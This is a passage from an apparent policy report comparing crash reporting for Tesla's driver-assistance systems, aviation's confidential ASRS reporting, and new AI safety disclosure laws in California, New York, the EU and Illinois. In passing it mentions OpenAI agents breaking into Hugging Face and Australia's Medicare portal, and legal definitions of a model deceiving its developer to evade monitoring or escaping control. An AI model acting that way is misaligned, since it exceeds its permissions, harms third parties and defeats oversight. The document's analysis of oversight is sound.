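Companies therefore have longer to report the worst crashes. The current version also does not require them to duplicate one another's reports or to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. It runs for three years from April 2025.

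The reporting period starts when a company has "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines as information from any source inside or outside the company, including news reports and customer complaints, whether or not the company has verified it. The deadline therefore does not depend on when senior managers hear of a crash, whereas in OpenAI's case it might have. A company that reports late or untruthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

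### What the reports are good for

NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that may indicate a defect. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into FSD after finding four reports of crashes in fog, sun glare or other conditions that reduced visibility. By May 2026 that investigation covered at least nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA also investigated cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic with FSD on, and whether Tesla's 2023 recall had fixed Autopilot's problems with inattentive drivers.

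The agency did not need a crash rate to start any of these investigations. Several crashes in fog are enough reason to ask whether a system has trouble in fog, even if it is safe on average.

NHTSA noticed that Tesla had filed some crash reports months after the crashes, and in August 2025 the agency began to examine why. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A year later the agency was still investigating how Tesla reports crashes, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026).

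### Counting crashes without counting miles

The reports cannot show whether Tesla's systems are becoming safer. Tesla's monthly total reached a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). But Tesla also had more cars on the road, and their owners were driving more miles with the systems on. If crashes double while mileage triples, crashes per mile fall by a third.

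According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Teslas send data to the company after a crash, while some other manufacturers may hear of one only if the owner complains, so the counts don't support a ranking of companies. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* reported that Tesla accounted for 85% of the driver-assistance crashes in the database. Tesla's better records probably explain part of that share.

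Tesla's published rate allows a rough check of its reports. Early in 2026, its customers drove more than 20 million miles a day with FSD. At one major collision per 5.3 million miles, that implies about 117 such collisions in a 31-day month, or half the July total. The gap may not mean that Tesla undercounts, because mileage may have grown by July, and the federal total also covers Autopilot, uses a longer period before impact, and includes crashes in which no airbag deployed. To measure each effect, an outsider would at least need to know which crashes involved FSD, and Tesla keeps that information from the public.

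Critics who estimate the missing mileage can make the same kind of mistake as Tesla. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Comparing this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for an ordinary driver made the robotaxis' crash rate look four times as high. However, a robotaxi operator must report even some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, while Tesla's figure for ordinary drivers uses the company's own definition of a minor collision.

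Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has made better comparisons possible. Its researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) used public data to calculate separate human crash rates for motorways and other roads in several American cities. Waymo publishes its safety research in peer-reviewed journals and compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. IIHS, an outside institute funded by insurers, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Voluntary disclosure worked well here, but it depended on Waymo's willingness to use a demanding comparison.

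### What the public cannot read

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was on the roads and in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. The agency tells companies to keep these requests narrow. It withholds the information until its chief counsel decides whether the request is valid.

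According to Artvoice, Tesla had redacted the written account in 99.9% of its 3,763 crash reports by mid-2026, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. This contrast weakens the argument that the accounts contain valuable commercial secrets, although Tesla's system may differ enough from its competitors' for some details to be worth protecting.

The public can still learn something from the remaining fields. In October 2025, other vehicles rear-ended two Teslas that had stopped on motorways in Florida and Arizona, and a driver died in each crash. Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance had been on. Because the company withheld the three confidential fields, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell which system it was or why the cars had stopped. The system might have braked for no reason, or the drivers might have fallen asleep or become ill. *Tesla confirms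 Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes similar redactions in the report on another fatal crash.

NHTSA can read the full reports, so it can still investigate, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether it is investigating the right things.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allowed the redactions. In a letter published by Markey's office (2026), they urged the agency to require companies to report miles driven, numbers of vehicles, road types, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. Outsiders could then calculate a crash rate and test Tesla's figure against it. According to the letter, NHTSA had recently described the order as an early-warning system that was not meant for comparing companies.

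The order also doesn't require NHTSA to check the statistics companies use in advertising. When Reuters asked about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred it to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading marketing. The commission declined to comment and had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

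## Confidential safety reports in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives more than 100,000 voluntary safety reports a year from American aviation, many from people describing their own mistakes. Tesla, by contrast, has to report crashes under a legal order. ASRS is probably the best-known success of voluntary reporting, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites it as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report.

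In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call and told their company, but, as NASA (2021) recounts, there was no way to share the information with other airlines. That December, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next spring. NASA began running it as the ASRS in April 1976.

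### From the cockpit to the database

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. They may describe something that went wrong or a hazard they noticed, such as a confusing chart. The FAA pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA because the FAA punishes people who break aviation rules and NASA has no power to do so. Under the FAA circular that governs the system, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask for information that could identify anyone in a report, and NASA will not provide it. The FAA says that NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

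According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, they send the responsible organisation a warning without identifying details. They select some reports for closer study, combine those about the same event, and may call the reporter with questions.

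NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, including company names. It time-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and address, returns the strip to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also destroys the original report. The anonymized version can go into a public database, though according to the FAA's *Business Rules* fewer than 20% of reports are added.

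The returned strip is the reporter's receipt. Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude and the FAA finds out from a controller. The FAA may still rule that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence,
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and
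- the pilot filed a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

Filing a report takes a pilot half an hour and works as insurance against penalties if a violation is discovered. A pilot therefore gains from filing even when discovery is unlikely, whereas an AI lab in that position may do better by staying silent.

The system does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. It leaves the names in these reports, so nobody can avoid the consequences of a crash by reporting it to NASA.

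### The airlines' own programmes

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to the company. A committee with members from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews the reports and tries to agree on a response. Boldmethod, a publisher of pilot training material, notes that these programmes also offer immunity to those who report. The committee can have a pilot retrained or get the airline to change a procedure, neither of which NASA can do. But employees have to trust a process that involves both their employer and their regulator, which is presumably easier with a union representative on the committee.

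The two systems overlap heavily despite NASA's independence. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, put the likely upper limit for the year at 126,000 ASRS reports. NASA expected airlines to forward 107,100 of these (85%) from their own programmes and individuals to send the other 18,900 directly. The direct route still matters for private pilots, who have no airline to report to, and for airline employees who do not trust their employer.

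Airlines can also report their own violations to the FAA through the separate Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, lists it as one of the FAA's three main voluntary programmes, alongside the ASRS and ASAP, and explains that the FAA uses the information to decide where to direct its oversight. Of the three, reports under this programme are the most like an AI company's incident reports, except that the airline is admitting a violation to an authority that could otherwise fine it.

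### Hazards found and corrected

The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports, and NASA had issued 7,436 warnings based on them, about one for every 278 reports. From 2014 to 2023, the largest group of warnings concerned the condition of airports.

NASA gives three examples from 2023. After a warning about taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. The FAA promised to correct charts that showed pilots and controllers different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. In Charlotte, where a crew had received wrong instructions on the ground, the airport already knew about the problem and was working with its controllers to prevent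 a repeat.

These successes are modest, and NASA selected the examples. Nobody can tell whether any of them prevented an accident. But a mismatch between two charts is the kind of fault that investigators would otherwise discover only after an accident. The system is also cheap, costing about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything. Its briefing states that the system "acts through and with the cooperation of others".

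### Why the reports cannot give a rate

The FAA warns that the database should generally not be used to determine trends or how incidents are distributed. Some people don't report incidents because they have never heard of the system, see no reason to report, or think their incident is too minor, so the reports cover an unknown fraction of the events that took place. Nobody investigates the reports outside the warning process, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ from the flight recorder data.

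Trends in the total number of reports can be misleading. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is not evidence that each flight became safer. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers' share of all reports jumped from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after they got a reporting programme of their own that sent copies to NASA. The new programme caused this increase, rather than a tenfold rise in controllers' mistakes.

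The system cannot be used to rank companies either, because NASA removes their names from the reports. Until 1995 it also removed the make and model of the aircraft. The designers gave up the ability to compare companies and aircraft to get more candid reports, which is sensible for a system meant to detect hazards.

### The compulsory system around it

Voluntary reports are one of several sources of information. The FAA's circular states that filing a voluntary report does not replace any report the law requires.

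| Arrangement | Who supplies the information | Who receives it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individuals, mostly through airlines | NASA | No |
| ASAP | Airline employees | Airline, union and FAA | No |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Airlines | FAA | No |
| Accident and serious incident reports | Aircraft operators | NTSB | Yes |

The FAA also licenses pilots, mechanics and airlines. It can suspend a licence or ground a whole type of aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The voluntary ASRS depends on this compulsory system for its main incentive to pilots, because a promise not to suspend a licence matters only to someone who needs one.

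Confidential reporting also depends on keeping three jobs separate. Airlines fly the aircraft, the FAA regulates the airlines, and the NTSB investigates accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Reporting can be compulsory without making people afraid to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, describes a 2014 EU aviation regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. The regulation requires the removal of identifying details and protects reporters from punishment under a principle called "just culture".

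### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), gave Congress the full analysis from the investigation.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. At that height over the eastern bank, a helicopter would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane approaching runway 33, or less if it strayed west. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Several Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that the route's altitude limits kept them clear of airliners. The FAA had not designed the route to do that, and it did not warn pilots of this on its chart.

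The danger was visible in data the FAA already held. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane 4,067 times. In 348 of those encounters, about one a week, the aircraft were 500 feet apart or less. Investigators mapped the encounters and found that one of the clusters was around the crash site. These figures came from flight-tracking data, which do not depend on pilots choosing to report, so they did not have the gaps that make the ASRS unsuitable for counting.

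One reason nobody acted on the reports is that a routine check seems to have lapsed. FAA rules required officials to review helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce any record of such reviews for the Washington area. The NTSB concluded that the reviews would have given the FAA a chance to spot the risk.

People had also raised concerns, including a retired FAA specialist who spent nine months checking the tower's compliance with procedures and told its manager that he was worried about conflicts with the helicopter routes. The FAA failed to see that the results of such checks pointed to a wider problem with traffic volume. Controllers coped by asking helicopter pilots to watch for and avoid aeroplanes, and a manager testified that staff would "just make it work". Each uneventful flight made the practice look safer than it was. Automatic conflict alerts were so common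 that controllers could be heard talking over them 18 times in the half-hour before the crash. Earlier research had estimated that more than 80% of such alerts were a nuisance.

The information was also scattered. FedScoop reported that the Army was unaware of some of the risks around the airport. The NTSB's case page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. The NTSB recommended that the Army start monitoring flight data from its helicopters and survey the pilots who fly them about what stops them from using safety reporting systems. Voluntary reporting seems to have been weak among these pilots, whose reports might have helped.

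The NTSB also blamed the crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, altimeter errors that the Army had not explained to its pilots, and a controller's heavy workload. But it listed the FAA's placement of the route first in its statement of probable cause, followed by the agency's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations.

The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB urgently recommended restrictions and six weeks after the crash. It could have done so years earlier. The separation of roles was incomplete because the FAA both runs the control towers and regulates aviation safety. The NTSB was independent but could only make recommendations, and it found that the FAA had failed to implement some of the NTSB's earlier recommendations.

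The board now wants the FAA to define "close encounter" and publish a database of where such encounters occur. Airlines, pilots and journalists could then notice a cluster that the responsible office had overlooked. This is a good reason to publish safety data even when a regulator already has them.

### Individuals and companies

The ASRS is weaker support for voluntary disclosure by AI companies than its reputation suggests. NASA states in its 2025 filing that ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses. A pilot who admits to a mistake has no share price to protect, and removing the airline's name from the report spares the employer embarrassment. Anonymity is also easier to provide among many thousands of pilots than among a handful of labs. If a report described agents breaking into a company that hosts AI models, most specialists would guess which lab was involved.

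The intended readers also differ. ASRS reports go first to analysts who understand them and can alert whoever can fix the problem, and the public sees only an edited selection. AI companies write their incident reports mostly for the public, which can criticise the company but usually cannot fix the problem.

A closer equivalent would let employees of AI labs report hazards to an outside body with no power to punish them, rather than only to their own company, as at OpenAI. These employees would need different protection from pilots. A pilot fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to suspend, while a lab employee is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act and to establish independent investigators.

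Those investigators would need evidence. NASA can safely destroy its original reports partly because airliners carry flight recorders, which the NTSB can examine after a crash with or without the airline's consent. Records of an AI agent's actions normally stay with the lab that ran it.

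## How voluntary AI practices became law

Voluntary practices in AI came before legal requirements, whereas the FAA already had the power to suspend pilots' licences when it invited them to report their own mistakes. Leading AI labs were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards when California, New York and the European Union made versions of both compulsory for the largest developers and added a duty to report serious incidents. Defenders of voluntary disclosure had predicted something like this. How much these laws help oversight depends on what lawmakers changed in the companies' practices and what they left to the companies.

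### Three sets of rules

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a bill that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as stricter. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice.

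Most of SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York first defined a large developer by computing power, then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | Voluntary practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
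| Safety framework | Company decides what to include and whether to publish | Company writes it on ten required subjects and publishes it | Similar, but a new state office can add rules | Company writes it and gives it to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Company decides the content and date | Public, no later than release | Similar | To the AI Office, normally by release |
| Incident report | OpenAI aims to publish simpler cases within six or 12 business days | To the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | To the state within 72 hours | To the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on severity |
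| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework describes how a company will identify and limit the most serious risks from its models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all had one before any law required it. In SB 53, California's legislature found that major developers had made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

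The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using models internally. The company describes its own approach to each subject. It also sets its own thresholds for deciding that a model could cause a catastrophe, so two labs can set very different thresholds and both comply. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

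The main change is that a lab's promises are now legally enforceable. A large developer faces a penalty if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The developer can still narrow its framework, as OpenAI did when it stopped assessing persuasion, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

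Legal enforcement gives labs a reason to promise less, because a lab that falls short of an ambitious framework now risks a lawsuit rather than just criticism. The $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. The small penalty probably limits this effect, but it also does less to deter labs from breaking their promises.

New York may make frameworks easier to compare. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul said the amendments would require frameworks with "standardized criteria". How comparable the frameworks become depends largely on whether the state's new office uses its rulemaking power to define those criteria itself.

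### System cards

Under SB 53, a lab must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A lab can include this information in its system card, so lawmakers largely adopted a document that labs already produced and set a deadline for publishing it.

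That deadline would have made Google's delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro much harder to defend. SB 53 exempts models that a lab shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but a court might well doubt that the exemption covers an "experimental" release to the public.

California's SB 53 replaced the vague "current industry frontier" of the 2023 White House commitments with a fixed amount of computing power. But outsiders do not know how much computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4.1, so they could not have told whether the law required a report on it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models those definitions cover.

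In one respect, SB 53 requires less than the companies promised in 2023. They agreed to report on societal risks such as bias, but the law covers only catastrophes in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law is stricter about redactions than some voluntary arrangements. A lab may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, had to agree not to reveal whether OpenAI had redacted their summary of its monitoring system.

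### Incident reports

For incident reports, the law came before the voluntary practice. OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment a year after Newsom signed SB 53. It said at the time that the AI community had no clear standard, though California had already set one for a much smaller class of events.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: a catastrophe, a death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers), and a death or injury caused by a loss of control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

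No one has reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal injured people or did $1 billion of damage, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the intrusions only if they met the fourth definition. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers both intrusions. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to consider extending incident reporting to loss-of-control events, with recommendations due by 16 November.

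New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, a difference that Pozza, Scott and White call a marked departure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but it may start later. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, while Hochul's memo describes New York's as beginning when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. Under that wording, a lab that investigated for three weeks before reaching a conclusion could miss California's deadline and still meet New York's.

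California and New York list the same basic contents for an incident report: the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's version. The list does not include the date the company discovered the incident, which California would need to check whether a report was late.

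California keeps these reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, the first due on 1 January 2027. SB 53 also does not require a lab to tell an organisation that the lab's agents entered its computers. The public and the victims may therefore learn more from voluntary disclosure than from the law. However, the law can give the state information from labs that would have published nothing voluntarily.

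### How companies shaped the rules

Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal closely resembles SB 53 in calling for public frameworks, system cards and a ban on lying about compliance. Anthropic also wanted companies to certify that they were following their frameworks. It suggested that the rules might apply to companies with annual revenue of at least about $100 million, or with research or capital spending of at least about $1 billion.

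SB 53 had been before the legislature since January 2025, and both it and Anthropic's text drew on what leading labs already did, so their resemblance does not show that California copied the company. The law also went further by requiring incident reports and regular summaries of the risks of internal use, and by adding protections for whistleblowers. However, its revenue threshold is five times the figure Anthropic had suggested.

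Critics worry that lawmakers adopt whatever suits the leading companies. These companies could easily accept requirements for frameworks and system cards, which they had already written. Measures that would have imposed new obligations fared worse. Newsom vetoed the stricter 2024 bill. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in the original RAISE Act, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The final act also lacked whistleblower protections and had lower fines than first proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

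Any weakness in SB 53 can spread to other states' laws. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, and New York amended its own law to match it more closely. DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard in these state laws. Similar laws make compliance simpler and let a regulator in one state use what another learns. But a definition that began as an industry habit can become hard to change once several states adopt it.

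Anthropic has since asked for more than its 2025 proposal contained. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The company proposed letting the government block dangerous models and basing penalties on worldwide revenue, with increases for repeated violations. Developers would also have to publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. These rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

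*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows how far Anthropic's position had moved. In 2024, the company expected a legal testing requirement eventually but thought it was not yet obvious what would work. By June 2026, it proposed that evaluators should see unredacted reports, judge whether the public redactions were material, and generally be free to publish anything except confidential information. The exception for confidential information matters because of what Reuters later reported about the company's negotiations with evaluators.

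The change is evidence against the view that companies support only laws that require what they already do. It fits the defenders' account that disclosure leads to a light law and then to a stronger one. But large companies may also gain from stricter rules that their rivals find harder to meet, and Anthropic's support for a proposal does not mean it will be enacted.

### Audits in Illinois and California

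Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual audits of large developers from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

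The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This is considerably better than access a lab can refuse. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, although the lab still hires the auditor. The public will see much less. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the lab must publish only a "high-level summary", within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

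The auditor checks whether the lab substantially complied with its own framework. If the lab promised in its framework to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, an auditor can confirm that the lab ran the test, even if the test was too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. Responsible Care certification had the same limitation. At the end of September, NPR reported that no law required outside evaluation of the models themselves.

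California has concentrated on who may carry out an audit. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires any company to obtain one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 will require auditors who check compliance with state law to register from January 2029. They may not have a business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. To carry out such an audit at Anthropic, Accenture would have to show that its agreement to promote Anthropic's products would not reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.

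SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential for more expert assessors. If someone sues a company over harm from a model, the fact that it had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives a careful lab some reason to pay for an audit, but a lab that expects a bad result has a reason not to, unless it also expects a court to ask why it had none. Tech trade associations opposed SB 813 in the legislature even though the audits were voluntary.

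Newsom's September order brought forward some deadlines, including the opening of the register, now due in 2027. It also asked for advice on placing credentialed assessors inside frontier labs and having them verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. If California made that verification compulsory, outsiders would also check documents that SB 53 now leaves to the labs.

### Another promise in Washington

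The federal government has taken a different course. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring their models, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, hiring an outside auditor or evaluator, and making an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed.

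Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. The four layers also include no promise to publish anything, since the outside auditor reports to the board committee. The 2023 commitments did include a promise to publish reports.

Those who fear that voluntary promises postpone legislation can point out that companies made their first set of promises to the White House in July 2023, and more than three years later the White House obtained another set instead of a law. Supporters can cite the accord's statement, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology evolves. Neither argument settles whether voluntary promises delay legislation, because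 Congress might not have passed a law even without them.

In March 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that the bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission, working with other agencies, to decide what developers of the largest models must disclose. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the commission, thought companies might be wary of giving the commission this role because critics accuse it of being politicised.

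A federal law could also remove existing duties. The White House released a plan to override state AI laws shortly before the bill appeared, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the company's June proposal. Without that condition, labs that want a single national rule could get one weaker than California's.

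### The burden on smaller companies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposes many disclosure mandates. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues on the firm's behalf that accurate reporting is expensive when mistakes bring penalties. A start-up may have no lawyers, even when it competes with a large company that may have thousands. If each state has different requirements, the cost multiplies, and the largest companies gain from rules meant to restrain them.

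This objection is reasonable against broad mandates but weak against SB 53. The law places no duties on companies that have not trained a model above its computing threshold. A smaller company that has trained one must report critical incidents and publish a short report on each new model, with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The law sets penalties only for companies with revenue above $500 million. The model report is close to the fact sheet Perault himself proposes, though his might also include scores on established benchmarks.

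His constitutional objection is more serious. American courts accept a duty to disclose commercial information most readily when it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. The federal appeals court that covers California has blocked two of the state's disclosure laws for technology companies. One required companies to assess the risks their services posed to children. The other required social media companies to report how they moderate content. In the case about children, the court held that constitutional limits apply even when only the government receives the report.

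A lab could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion rather than a fact. The state could reply that a report on tests the lab has already run is factual. If courts sided with the lab, lawmakers would have to rely more on figures with fixed definitions, such as how much computing power a lab uses. Anthropic's automation index might not qualify, since it depends on a rater's judgement about who led the work.

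### What the laws do not ask labs to measure

None of these laws requires a lab to report how much of its research AI carries out. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The EU's code asks for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop other models. A lab could answer with Anthropic's index, OpenAI's task lengths or a paragraph with no figures.

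In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus on models that labs use for sensitive work such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use them. They propose 15 questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. For example, a lab would report the average share of its inference (the computing power used to run models) that went to internal models over the previous month, and how long these models typically work without human direction.

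The researchers recognise that companies may not answer everything, so they give priority to four subjects:

- the worrying behaviour that the lab monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- the safeguards on internal models
- the proportion of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how

Only the last calls for a figure. That figure has a clear denominator and would be easier to check than Anthropic's index, but it could still mislead. If experts reviewed 90 minor changes and left 10 major ones to an AI, the lab would report 90%. A regulator would need separate figures for major and minor changes, based on a definition the lab had not written.

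Charnock and colleagues want labs to report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted outsiders would get the details. This schedule would work better than tying reports to product launches, because a lab can use a model internally for months without releasing it.

They also discuss the drawbacks of disclosure. A lab that reported a sharp increase in computing power for internal AI research could prompt its competitors to increase theirs. Disclosure could also discourage labs from examining their own practices closely, because they might have to publish what they find. In Dye's terms, such a lab would be silent because it had no evidence, so a legal duty to hand over existing assessments would not help.

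The paper is less convincing on whether labs would report honestly. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but think labs have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. The record can expose them only if someone eventually obtains contrary evidence. The paper's other suggestion, to combine reports with outside access, is stronger. METR did this when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models for a single assessment.

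### The missing training-data summaries

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template in which the European Commission defines what the summary must contain. The summaries are meant to help copyright holders, privacy regulators and researchers find out what companies train their models on.

Seven months later, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from a leading developer. OpenAI, Google and xAI were among those that had not published one. Some companies had written a paragraph or two about training data elsewhere, but these fell far short of the template. The researchers found only five summaries to assess, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face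 and the Swiss AI project, while Microsoft's failed.

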